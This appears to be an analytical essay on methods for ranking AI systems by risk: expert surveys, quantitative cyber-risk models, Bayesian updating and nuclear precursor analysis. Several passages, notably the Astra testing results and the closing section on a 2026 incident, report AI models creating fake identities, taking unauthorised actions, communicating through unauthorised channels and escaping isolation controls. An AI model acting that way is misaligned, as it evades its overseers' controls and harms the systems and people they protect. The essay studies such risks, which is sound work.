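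OpenAI based its rating on test results, so the reversal shows the risk of ranking models from one set of measurements, not how well independent experts would have done. Some of the contrary evidence was available at launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's system card described outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, but the launch announcement left them out. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress them. Still, an expert who had read the system card could have predicted that Astra would do worse than Sol in a supply-chain test and better in OpenAI's own test, but could not have expressed both predictions if asked only which model was riskier.

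## How AI risks and systems are ranked today

Most published rankings cover kinds of risk, companies, specialised tools or software flaws, not AI models. A ranking of one of these can't be converted into a ranking of another. Even if experts agree that cyberattacks are a graver risk than fraud, a developer with two models still doesn't know which would help an attacker more.

### Ranking kinds of risk

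In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk under two conditions: "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

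Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
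| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The five risks have nearly the same average severity, with only 0.05 points between the first and the fifth. They differ more in their probability of catastrophe, but ranking by that measure moves competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) from joint first to fourth. Even then, all the intervals in the table overlap with one another.

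The order differed again on a third question, in which all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only 20th by severity.

One possible reason is that different people answered the two questions. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. If two risks are equally bad but the specialists in one are more pessimistic, that risk will rank higher even if no single expert thinks it is worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields.

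The order also changes when experts assume pragmatic mitigations. The probability for competitive dynamics then falls from about 17% to 7%, below environmental harm at 12%. A government that intends to act would therefore do better to use the order with mitigations, although their description was so brief that each expert may have imagined a different set.

Saeri and colleagues defined consensus for two other questions: who is most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it. They set no such standard for severity, because the experts had given distributions instead of single ratings. The experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, the figure that attracts the most attention. By the third round they had seen one another's answers twice, so any agreement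 among them wasn't independent.

The percentages are harder to defend than the order of the risks. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a convenient reference level. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, omits this caution in a heading that reads that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. It attributes the figure to experts' judgement only in the text below the heading.

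The experts may also have had different events in mind. One thinking of a computer worm that causes $100 billion in losses and one thinking of a pandemic that kills a million people could both enter 20%. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey.

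Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability of the 18 risks, and it shouldn't be calculated as though the risks were independent, because they can overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But if every catastrophe also counted under the most probable heading, the chance of any catastrophe would be only 21.5%.

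Nobody can check these forecasts until 2030. Even then, if no catastrophe has happened, all 24 risks will be tied at zero and there will be no observed order to compare with the experts' ranking. The lower levels of the scale are more promising, because "substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million in losses. Researchers could start comparing the experts' probabilities for that level with incident records now.

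### Ranking companies, tools and flaws

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Outside experts review each company's policies and practices and give grades from A to F. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first of seven companies with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The published grades are averages, so they do not show how far the reviewers disagreed.

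A company's grade doesn't show how dangerous its models are. Anthropic came first in this index, yet its Mythos 5 model took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's security test. A careful company can still build a more dangerous model because the model is more capable. It is also possible for a careless company to have no dangerous models. To test the index, researchers would need each company's incident counts and exposure.

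The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) comes closer to ranking systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed 57 specialised programs, such as those that design proteins, and sorted them into coloured bands. They considered how useful each tool could be for misuse and how easily people could get it. Thirteen tools were placed in the red band. The index doesn't order tools within a band, so the 78 possible pairs of red tools are unranked. No biological attacks are known to have used such tools, so the index can't be compared with outcomes.

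The AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security foundation OWASP, scores flaws in AI agents from 0 to 10. An analyst starts with a flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and adjusts it for features of the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. The result is still a severity score, and CVSS has a poor record of predicting which flaws attackers will exploit. The AI system also can't rank whole agents without a rule for combining the scores of an agent's flaws, because an agent with one flaw rated 9 isn't necessarily riskier than an agent with thirty flaws rated 6.

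### From a scenario to an annual loss

These schemes don't estimate how much harm a system would cause. Nuclear engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a sequence of events and calculates its probability from the probabilities of the events. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2025, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise as

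P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the probability of harm is 0.001. Wisakanto and colleagues place such results in bands that span orders of magnitude.

Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI have a more detailed methodology with six steps: choose scenarios, divide each into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose benchmarks, ask experts how AI at each benchmark level would change the factors, and combine the answers in a simulation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

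A scenario specifies who attacks whom and how. The examples in the methodology allow 560 combinations, which the researchers reduced to nine. They removed unrealistic combinations and those in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The remaining scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to attacks by a leading state's spies. Scenarios chosen this way can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

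In one scenario, a gang of about ten experienced criminals attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks into the company's network through a flaw in a public website, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The expected annual loss depends on the number of gangs, the number of attacks per gang, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage per success.

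An attack succeeds only if the gang completes every necessary step, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. For the baseline, in which attackers get no useful help from AI, they relied on surveys, past cases and the opinion of a security expert. They put the chance of spreading from the first computer to others at 65%, of collecting the data at 90% and of encrypting it at 80%. All the steps together gave 6.4%, and the baseline was

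10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are poorly supported. The damage estimate includes an average ransom of $550,000, which the researchers derived from a lower survey figure by assuming that the ratio of mean to median hadn't changed since an earlier survey. They also assumed that 30% of victims pay, although in one survey 56% had paid and recovered their data. Using 56% would raise the estimated damage per attack by about 18%.

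The researchers compared part of the baseline with recorded payments. Scaled up to roughly 3,000 criminals, it implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, while the analysis company Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size. But the number of criminals is an assumption, and an overestimate of the number of attacks could cancel out an underestimate of their success rate.

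To test whether its expert reviewers were paying attention, SaferAI also secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer had to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test shows that this reviewer could spot planted errors, but he may still have shared the researchers' mistakes.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

To add AI to a scenario, the researchers need a measurement that exists for many models. They use Cybench, a benchmark with tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark with flaws in real software. In an earlier pilot, they used only Cybench and linked it to a single factor.

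Researchers sort a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a gang with full access to that model is to complete a given step. If the experts do this for several tasks, the researchers can look up an estimate for any model with a score on the benchmark.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20. The researchers counted the five tasks that Anthropic didn't run as failures, which made the score 20 out of 42, or 48%. They then assumed the model could solve the easiest 48% of the tasks and nothing harder. Among those tasks, the hardest one they had estimates for was number 19, which took the fastest human team 43 minutes.

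For a model at this level, the most likely probability of spreading through the company's network was 70%, compared with 65% in the baseline. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 45% to 86%. For a model that could solve nearly the whole benchmark, the most likely value was 71%. The estimated effect of AI on this step is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty about it. The researchers admit that neither benchmark is ideal for this step, and chose Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers.

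BountyBench has no measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank its 47 tasks in four ways and combined the results into one ranking from easiest to hardest. OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. It had failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three that were ranked much harder.

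This rule can place very different systems at the same level. A system that solved only task 47, the hardest, would be placed at level 9, because the numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 45. So would a system that solved only the nine easiest tasks. The researchers also seem to have made a mistake in applying the rule to the human experts' estimates. The experts hadn't assessed task 14, so the researchers instead used a task they call number 13, but their own list of assessed tasks numbers it 16. If the list is correct, they read the human estimates at too high a level.

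If the estimated risk rises with every level of a benchmark, converting the scores to dollars leaves the AI models in the same order. The experts' judgement then adds an estimate of the size of the risk but can't correct the ranking. It affects the order only when two benchmarks rank the models differently, for example when model A does better on Cybench and model B does better on BountyBench.

### The simulation and its results

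For every factor and level, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers fit a distribution to these answers. A program then draws a value for each factor, always from the same expert within one run, and calculates the annual loss. For attacks on small companies, 100,000 runs gave these results:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely loss | 95th percentile |
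|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1,749 million |
| A model that masters both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. The $103 million isn't comparable to the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses while the simulated losses have a very skewed distribution. The probabilities of success can be roughly compared. Multiplying the most likely values for the same steps gives about 11% with the AI of late 2025 and 14% with the stronger model, compared with 6.4% in the baseline.

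The first row of the table was soon out of date. It relied on a Cybench score of 55%, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%.

The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The expected loss fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given for these estimates is that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers.

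The researchers suspect that part of the decrease comes from how the estimators set their ranges. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with the average

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for a factor is most likely 10, with a range from 5 to 50, which gives an average of 15.8. If an estimator thinks AI changes nothing but gives a narrower range of 8 to 12, the average drops 37% to 10, even though the most likely value is still 10. A scenario's rank can therefore depend on how wide the estimators made their ranges.

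Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but believe the models can help with relative questions, such as which risks to prioritise. Relying on the models for this would be reasonable if the errors were similar in every scenario. The example of the two ranges suggests they aren't, since the effect is largest where the baseline is most skewed.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

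SaferAI's approach assumes that experts can answer several narrow questions better than one broad question about total risk, and the methodology of Murray and colleagues gives sensible reasons for this. An expert on phishing may know nothing about ransom negotiations, but a broad question makes them answer for both. Narrow questions are also easier to match with benchmarks, and the answers show where experts disagree. In the ransomware study, the nine experts' estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities. Estimates of the total alone would not have shown which part to investigate.

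The same paper gives reasons against dividing a risk too finely. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on past successes without knowing how each one happened. People building a model have to list the routes, and they will miss some. If there are three ways in, each with a 20% chance of success, and the attacker can try all of them, the chance that at least one works is 49%. A model that includes only two of them gives 36%. Fault-tree models can include an allowance for unknown routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

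Errors also compound when an analyst multiplies the experts' estimates. If an attack has ten steps and the experts overestimate each probability by 10%, the result is 2.6 times too high. Independent errors compound less because some cancel out. If each estimate is equally likely to be 1.1 times too high or 1.1 times too low, the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.35. Experts who have read the same reports and discussed their answers in a workshop are likely to share some errors, so the actual error is probably somewhere between these two cases.

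Multiplying the factors' averages also introduces an error if the factors depend on one another. Suppose an expert thinks two futures are equally likely, one with 10 gangs that succeed 5% of the time and one with 30 gangs that succeed 15% of the time. Multiplying the average number of gangs by the average success rate gives 20 × 0.1 = 2, but the correct average is (0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2.5. SaferAI's researchers recognise that easier attacks could attract more attackers and that their models don't account for this.

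When an analyst ranks two AI models on the same scenario with the same steps, a shared error affects both and usually doesn't change their order. Rankings of different scenarios are less reliable because the error compounds with each step. If experts underestimate the probability of every step by 10%, their estimate for a six-step attack is 53% of its true probability, and their estimate for a 14-step attack is 23%. The longer attack would look less than half as likely, relative to the shorter one, as it really is.

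In its papers, SaferAI argues for narrow questions but doesn't report a direct test of them. In the nuclear simulators, two teams that divided tasks this way underestimated some of the hardest ones because they left out diagnosis. This is stronger evidence against dividing tasks carelessly than against dividing them at all. A proper test would randomly assign half a panel to the broad question and half to the narrow ones, using attacks whose success rates the researchers could later learn.

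The work required of experts is also an obstacle. The ransomware model has ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so each expert has to give about 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. One of them gave a figure one third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

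### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts were scarce, human panels estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, the one on ransomware. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the effect in all nine, answering in the roles of five different security experts, and included ransomware so that they could compare its estimates with the human ones. The simulated losses and the 70% in the examples above come from Claude's estimates. In the Cybench example, Claude was therefore estimating how much a model with its own score would help criminals. One human expert checked all the estimates for plausibility.

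In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the damage were all 70% lower, their product would be less than 3% of the human figure. In the simulation, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

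The language model may still have been right. One of its written reasons was that Cybench contains only competition tasks, which is a fair argument for expecting AI to help less in real attacks, and nobody has tested the human estimates either. But if the language model underestimates quantities more than probabilities, it will rank scenarios in which AI mainly attracts new attackers too low, compared with those in which AI mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed.

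The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but the researchers warn that this may only be because the roles were too similar. If the errors in five answers have a correlation of 0.8, the answers are worth only about 1.2 independent ones, by the same correction used for families of similar test prompts. A second round of estimates, in which the language model received the combined results of the first, didn't noticeably improve the answers, whereas people in Delphi studies usually learn from one another.

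Some of the language model's estimates also contradicted its instructions, which said that an AI able to solve a given task could solve all the easier ones. An AI able to solve a harder task should therefore help attackers at least as much, yet the language model sometimes gave a lower estimate for the harder task. This may have happened because the easier task was more relevant to the step, or because the difficulty ranking was wrong. Either way, a more capable AI system could be rated less risky. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but the experts saw all the tasks side by side, which may have prompted them to keep their answers in order.

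SaferAI ran several other checks on a language model as an estimator. The model captured some of the differences in difficulty between Cybench tasks from their descriptions, raised its estimates for harder tasks overall, and adjusted them sensibly for stronger attackers and better defences. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. For AI models with known scores on both benchmarks, switching from one benchmark to the other changed the estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points.

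Only the first of these checks compares the language model's answers with recorded facts, namely how long human teams took to solve the tasks. Those times had been public since 2024, so the model may have seen them in training. The other checks show only that the model is consistent or resembles some human experts.

Using language models from several companies would make the answers more varied, but not necessarily independent. Five models might all put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity or its future, at about 10% because they learned that figure from the same surveys and articles. Their agreement would then be little more than a summary of what people have already written, and there is no record of such catastrophes to check the figure against.

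Researchers could learn more from questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how much money ransomware gangs will collect or how many companies of a certain size they will attack. They could put the same questions to a language model and to human experts, and score both as Cooke scores experts on calibration questions. The events would have to happen after the model's training ended, and the model would have to answer without access to later news.

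## Ordering AI systems without incident records and revising the order

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of six AI agents is most likely to break into a computer system without permission, but none has done so in public use. The regulator could ask experts to rank the agents, then revise the ranking as incidents occur. No published study appears to have done this from start to finish for AI systems, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

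| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the harmful event and the system | Standard in the nuclear simulator studies |
| 2. Fix the exposure | Standard in reliability engineering |
| 3. Separate probability per use, amount of use and severity | SaferAI's risk models make a finer division, but the estimated effects of AI are untested |
| 4. Collect comparisons | Tried with nuclear instructors and aircraft wiring experts |
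| 5. Check the answers | Tests detect guessing but not shared errors |
| 6. Fit relative rates | Tried on aircraft wiring, where the anchor didn't fit |
| 7. Report ties and uncertainty | The statistics are standard, but the rule for ties below is a proposal |
| 8. Record the order before results arrive | Researchers recorded predictions in the simulator studies and the biology trial, but not an order of AI systems |
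| 9. Update the order with incidents | The statistics are standard, but their use on expert rankings of AI systems is a proposal |

### Defining what the experts compare

The regulator first has to define a break-in, including whether failed attempts count and whether access to three machines at one company is one incident or three. If the definition is vague, the experts may answer different questions, and nobody will be able to check their order later.

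The experts should compare whole systems. Jackson and colleagues also prefer to assess the risk of a system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. An agent with open internet access should therefore be ranked separately from the same agent behind a filter. Ranking only the models could put the products in the wrong order, because a dangerous model with strict safeguards may cause fewer incidents than a less dangerous one without them.

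The unit of exposure can also change the order. If agents A and B have the same failure rate per hour, but A works for ten hours on a typical task and B for one, A will look ten times worse per task.

The third step prevents experts from mixing up three different quantities. The figures in this table are invented:

| Agent | Probability of a break-in per task | Tasks a month | Expected break-ins | Average damage | Expected damage |
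|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50,000 | 1 million | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| B | 1 in 200,000 | 10 million | 50 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 5 million | 5 | $1 million | $5 million |

Agent A is the most likely to cause a break-in on any one task, B causes the most break-ins overall, and C does the most damage. An expert asked only which agent is riskiest could defend any of the three. So it makes sense to ask experts for the probability of a break-in per task, take the number of tasks from the developers' logs, and estimate the damage separately.

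This division works less well for misuse. People who want to cause harm will choose the system that helps them most, so the amount of harmful use depends on the system's abilities. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately because AI could both attract new attackers and speed up existing ones.

### Collecting and recording the order

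The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Simplified Expert Elicitation Guideline for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* (Boring, Gertman and colleagues, 2005) is for analysts who need a failure probability and can't get one from data. Under the guideline, the analyst gives every expert the same written problem and states what the estimate should include. Each expert explains the problem back to the analyst and gives reasons before giving a number, because earlier studies had run into trouble when experts had to give numbers too soon. If the estimates differ by more than a factor of three, the experts meet to discuss them, usually within a week.

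Most of these rules would also suit paired comparisons of AI agents. For each pair, an expert could read two descriptions in the same format, choose the agent more likely to break in during 10,000 tasks and give a reason. Six agents make 15 pairs. Including two versions of each agent, with and without a certain safeguard, would make 12 items and 66 pairs, which could still be compared in a day.

The analyst would add a few pairs whose order is already known and look for circular triads. It would also help to let experts answer "no noticeable difference", which the 1984 nuclear trial did not allow. The Bradley–Terry model can then turn the answers into relative rates.

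The analyst should publish the ranking before any results arrive, along with the system versions, the safeguards, the unit of exposure and the rule for counting incidents. An analyst who settles these details afterwards can make almost any ranking look good. The published ranking should also show ties. For example, the analyst might rank one system above another only if there is at least an 80% probability that it is riskier. The threshold is arbitrary, but the analyst should choose it in advance.

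### How incidents change the order

Suppose the experts' comparisons imply that system A is four times as likely to fail as system B. Using an anchor, the analyst estimates 0.020 incidents per unit of exposure for A and 0.005 for B. A unit might be 1,000 hours of agent work.

To combine these estimates with later incidents, the analyst needs to express how uncertain they are. The gamma distribution is a convenient choice for an unknown rate. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a/b, and we can think of it as the knowledge gained from seeing a incidents in b units of exposure. If incidents then follow a Poisson distribution and the system has y of them in n units, the updated distribution is

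Gamma(a + y, b + n).

Suppose system A starts with a Gamma(2, 100) prior and system B with a Gamma(2, 400) prior. A then runs for 300 units without an incident, while B has one incident in 100 units.

| System | Before | Mean | Incidents | After | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gamma(2, 100) | 0.020 | 0 in 300 units | Gamma(2, 400) | 0.005 |
| B | Gamma(2, 400) | 0.005 | 1 in 100 units | Gamma(3, 500) | 0.006 |

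B now looks slightly riskier than A, but the distributions overlap so much that this reversal means little. The probability that A is the riskier system has fallen from 90% to 40%. Under the 80% rule, the analyst would have put A first before the incidents but would now report a tie, because the probability that B is riskier is only 60%.

### How much weight the experts deserve

The result also depends on the strength of the starting estimates. Gamma(2, 100) and Gamma(10, 500) both have a mean of 0.020, but the second represents five times as much evidence. The table keeps the starting means for A and B and changes only the strength.

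| Experts' knowledge of each system, in incidents | Top of the starting 90% range divided by the bottom | A's mean after | B's mean after | Probability that B is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 0.0029 | 0.0067 | 79% |
| 2 | 13 | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.0080 | 0.0056 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0052 | 3% |

If the experts' knowledge counted as much as 2.5 incidents instead of 2, the order would not reverse. Nobody can judge such a small difference in expertise, so the analyst should always show the order for several weights on the experts' knowledge.

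We can't determine the right strength from the comparisons alone, because twelve experts who all put A first may share an error, as in the earlier examples. The second column of the table is more useful, because we can compare it with how accurate experts have been elsewhere. In the nuclear simulator studies, different teams' estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of 10 to 100, which fits a strength of one or two incidents. A strength of ten would mean that the experts know the rate to within a range whose top is about three times its bottom, and I know of no evidence that anyone can estimate AI incident rates that precisely.

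An analyst can also check whether the results were surprising. A had a 6% chance of completing 300 units without a failure at a strength of two incidents, and a 0.9% chance at a strength of ten. In the second case the formula still puts A first, but A's lack of failures suggests the experts were too confident.

The calculation so far treats the errors in the estimates for A and B as unrelated. But if the anchor was wrong, both starting estimates are too high or both are too low, and A's clean record should lower the estimate for B as well. In the extreme case, the ratio of four to one is exactly right and only the general level is uncertain. The combined data then give means of 0.0071 for A and 0.0018 for B, and no number of incidents could reverse the order. The errors are probably partly related, since experts can be wrong about both the level and the ratio.

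Updating also assumes that the system stays the same. If B's developer retrains the agent after the incident, the old record describes a system no longer in use. Murray and colleagues avoid basing their estimates on incident reports for a similar reason, because the reports may be of little use in predicting how new models behave. An analyst could give old incidents and old exposure half weight, though choosing that weight is another judgement.

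Some new information is qualitative. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger a review, and that reviewing on a fixed schedule isn't enough. The NRC guideline suggests asking each expert separately whether late information would change their estimate, and reconvening the panel if it would. The analyst must then avoid counting an incident twice. If the experts have already raised B because of its break-in, adding the same break-in to the formula will exaggerate its effect.

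### The missing anchor for catastrophic harm

For catastrophes, there is no observed rate to anchor the experts' relative rates. Widely used chatbots have existed for about four years. If they have caused no catastrophe in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which is far too high to be reassuring. Murray and colleagues mention that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons likewise gives an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. These bounds apply to all AI systems together, so they don't help rank them.

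There are no catastrophes to compare a whole risk model with, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of it, for example by comparing one of its estimates with the results of a controlled trial of uplift.

Test failures are the most easily available substitute for an anchor. Testers know the number of runs, can repeat them, and can give each system the same task. But a failure in a test isn't a catastrophe, and the testers may have removed safeguards or chosen tasks unusually likely to provoke failures. If 1% of test runs fail, the rate of serious incidents in public use could be a thousand or a million times lower. If that factor is the same for every system, the test order still holds, though the size of the risk is unknown. The order may change if one system has much better safeguards than another.

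Near misses in real use seem closer to what we want to measure, and nuclear regulators have decades of experience with them.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The NRC has run a programme to study near misses since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. It calls them precursors, which are events that could have damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts rank each event by how probable core damage was, given what had happened, or by how much the event raised that probability.

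Analysts begin with the reports that nuclear plants must file when safety equipment fails or a plant departs from its licensed conditions. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 such reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 qualified as precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Faulty equipment qualifies as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

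To estimate how often core damage will occur, analysts add up the probabilities for all the precursors and divide by the years of reactor operation:

estimated rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / reactor-years.

If three near misses in 100 reactor-years had probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 of becoming accidents, the estimated accident rate is about 0.000011 per reactor-year, or one accident in 90,000 reactor-years. This method produces an estimate even if no accident has happened, and we lack such an estimate for AI.

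This evidence is useful because counts of actual accidents give very rough results and leave out near misses. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is a rate of 0.00033 per reactor-year, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.001, averaged over old and new reactors. The count excludes the near miss at Fukushima Daini in 2011. The earthquake and tsunami that destroyed neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi left Daini with one of its four external power lines, but its operators managed to avoid core damage.

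Wheatley and colleagues also write that every major nuclear accident had precursors. The risk they estimate from American precursors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level similar to that in the plants' own risk models.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because analysts use risk models to calculate the probability for each precursor. If a model leaves out a route to core damage, the precursor estimate will usually leave it out too. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. This counts against the models, but it also supports collecting near misses, which showed where the models were incomplete.

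Adding up the probabilities also tends to overestimate the risk. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares this sum with three alternative methods in order to find out how much the bias matters. We can see where it comes from in a small example. Suppose an accident requires a power cut, which has a 10% chance in a given year, and a failed backup generator, which has an independent chance of 1%. The true probability of an accident is 0.001 a year. Analysts who record every near miss can expect to add:

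| Event | Probability in a year | Probability of an accident, given the event | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut only | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| Failed generator only | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.00090 |
| Both | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00100 |
| Total | | | 0.00289 |

The total is nearly three times the true probability because it includes the same accident three times. If an accident required three rare failures instead of two, the total would be about seven times the true probability. A ranking based on such sums could therefore place a system with three safeguards as riskier than one with two, even if their true risks were equal.

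### Whether minor incidents predict catastrophes

The nuclear record is fairly clear evidence against ranking by the number of near misses. Hunter reports 74 precursors in the United States from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of external power, made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times the risk of each of the other 72.

The South Texas plant had three of the ten precursors in 2024, more than any other site. In two of them, the probability of core damage was only three or four in a million (one of these figures was preliminary). A single precursor at the NRC's threshold for "important" events, one in 10,000, would carry as much risk as 25 events at four in a million. Ranking the plants by that year's count would therefore reveal little about which was closest to an accident.

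*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and 58 in the following two years. The number per year didn't fall, but the estimated rate of core damage dropped from 0.0023 to 0.00016 per reactor-year. Sattison attributes this to better equipment and fewer linked failures. Some of the drop may instead be due to Three Mile Island, which happened in the earlier period and to which the NRC assigned a core damage probability of 1. Wheatley and colleagues object to that figure because a stuck valve could have closed and prevented the accident.

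Precursors may reveal no difference in risk between systems. The 169 early events came from about 19,400 reports, yet the results showed no difference between reactor types, ages or manufacturers. The reactors may have been equally safe, or the analysts may have missed a difference because their early models used almost the same event sequences for every plant of a given type. An AI developer with a dozen near misses and no accepted model of how they lead to catastrophe is in a much worse position to compare its systems' risks.

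Ranking AI systems by their minor incidents gives the right order for catastrophes only if a similar share of those incidents becomes catastrophic in every system. Suppose agent A has 40 minor incidents per million tasks, and one in 10,000 of them would lead to a catastrophe. Agent B has only ten, but one in 1,000 would. B is then 2.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, even though A has four times as many minor incidents. This could easily happen with AI, because a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes but get further when it does something harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had opposite results in two safety tests, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

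Minor incidents are better evidence when they have the same causes as the feared catastrophe. For example, an agent repeatedly disabling its monitoring is better evidence than an agent giving bad legal advice, however often, because a catastrophe would also have to get past the monitoring. Analysts could therefore ask experts which of two near misses came closer to serious harm, and rank the events before ranking the systems, though this is only a proposal. The experts would still have to imagine the rest of the accident, but they could start from something that had happened.

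### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, and got around the controls that isolated them from the internet.

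This is one of the first serious incidents that a ranking of agents could use, but it is hard to say which system it belongs to. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. The public couldn't use that model. By the definition in the first step, it is a different item from any OpenAI product, so adding the break-in to Sol's record would be a mistake. The incident may still be evidence about Sol if the two models had similar training, but experts would again have to judge how much.

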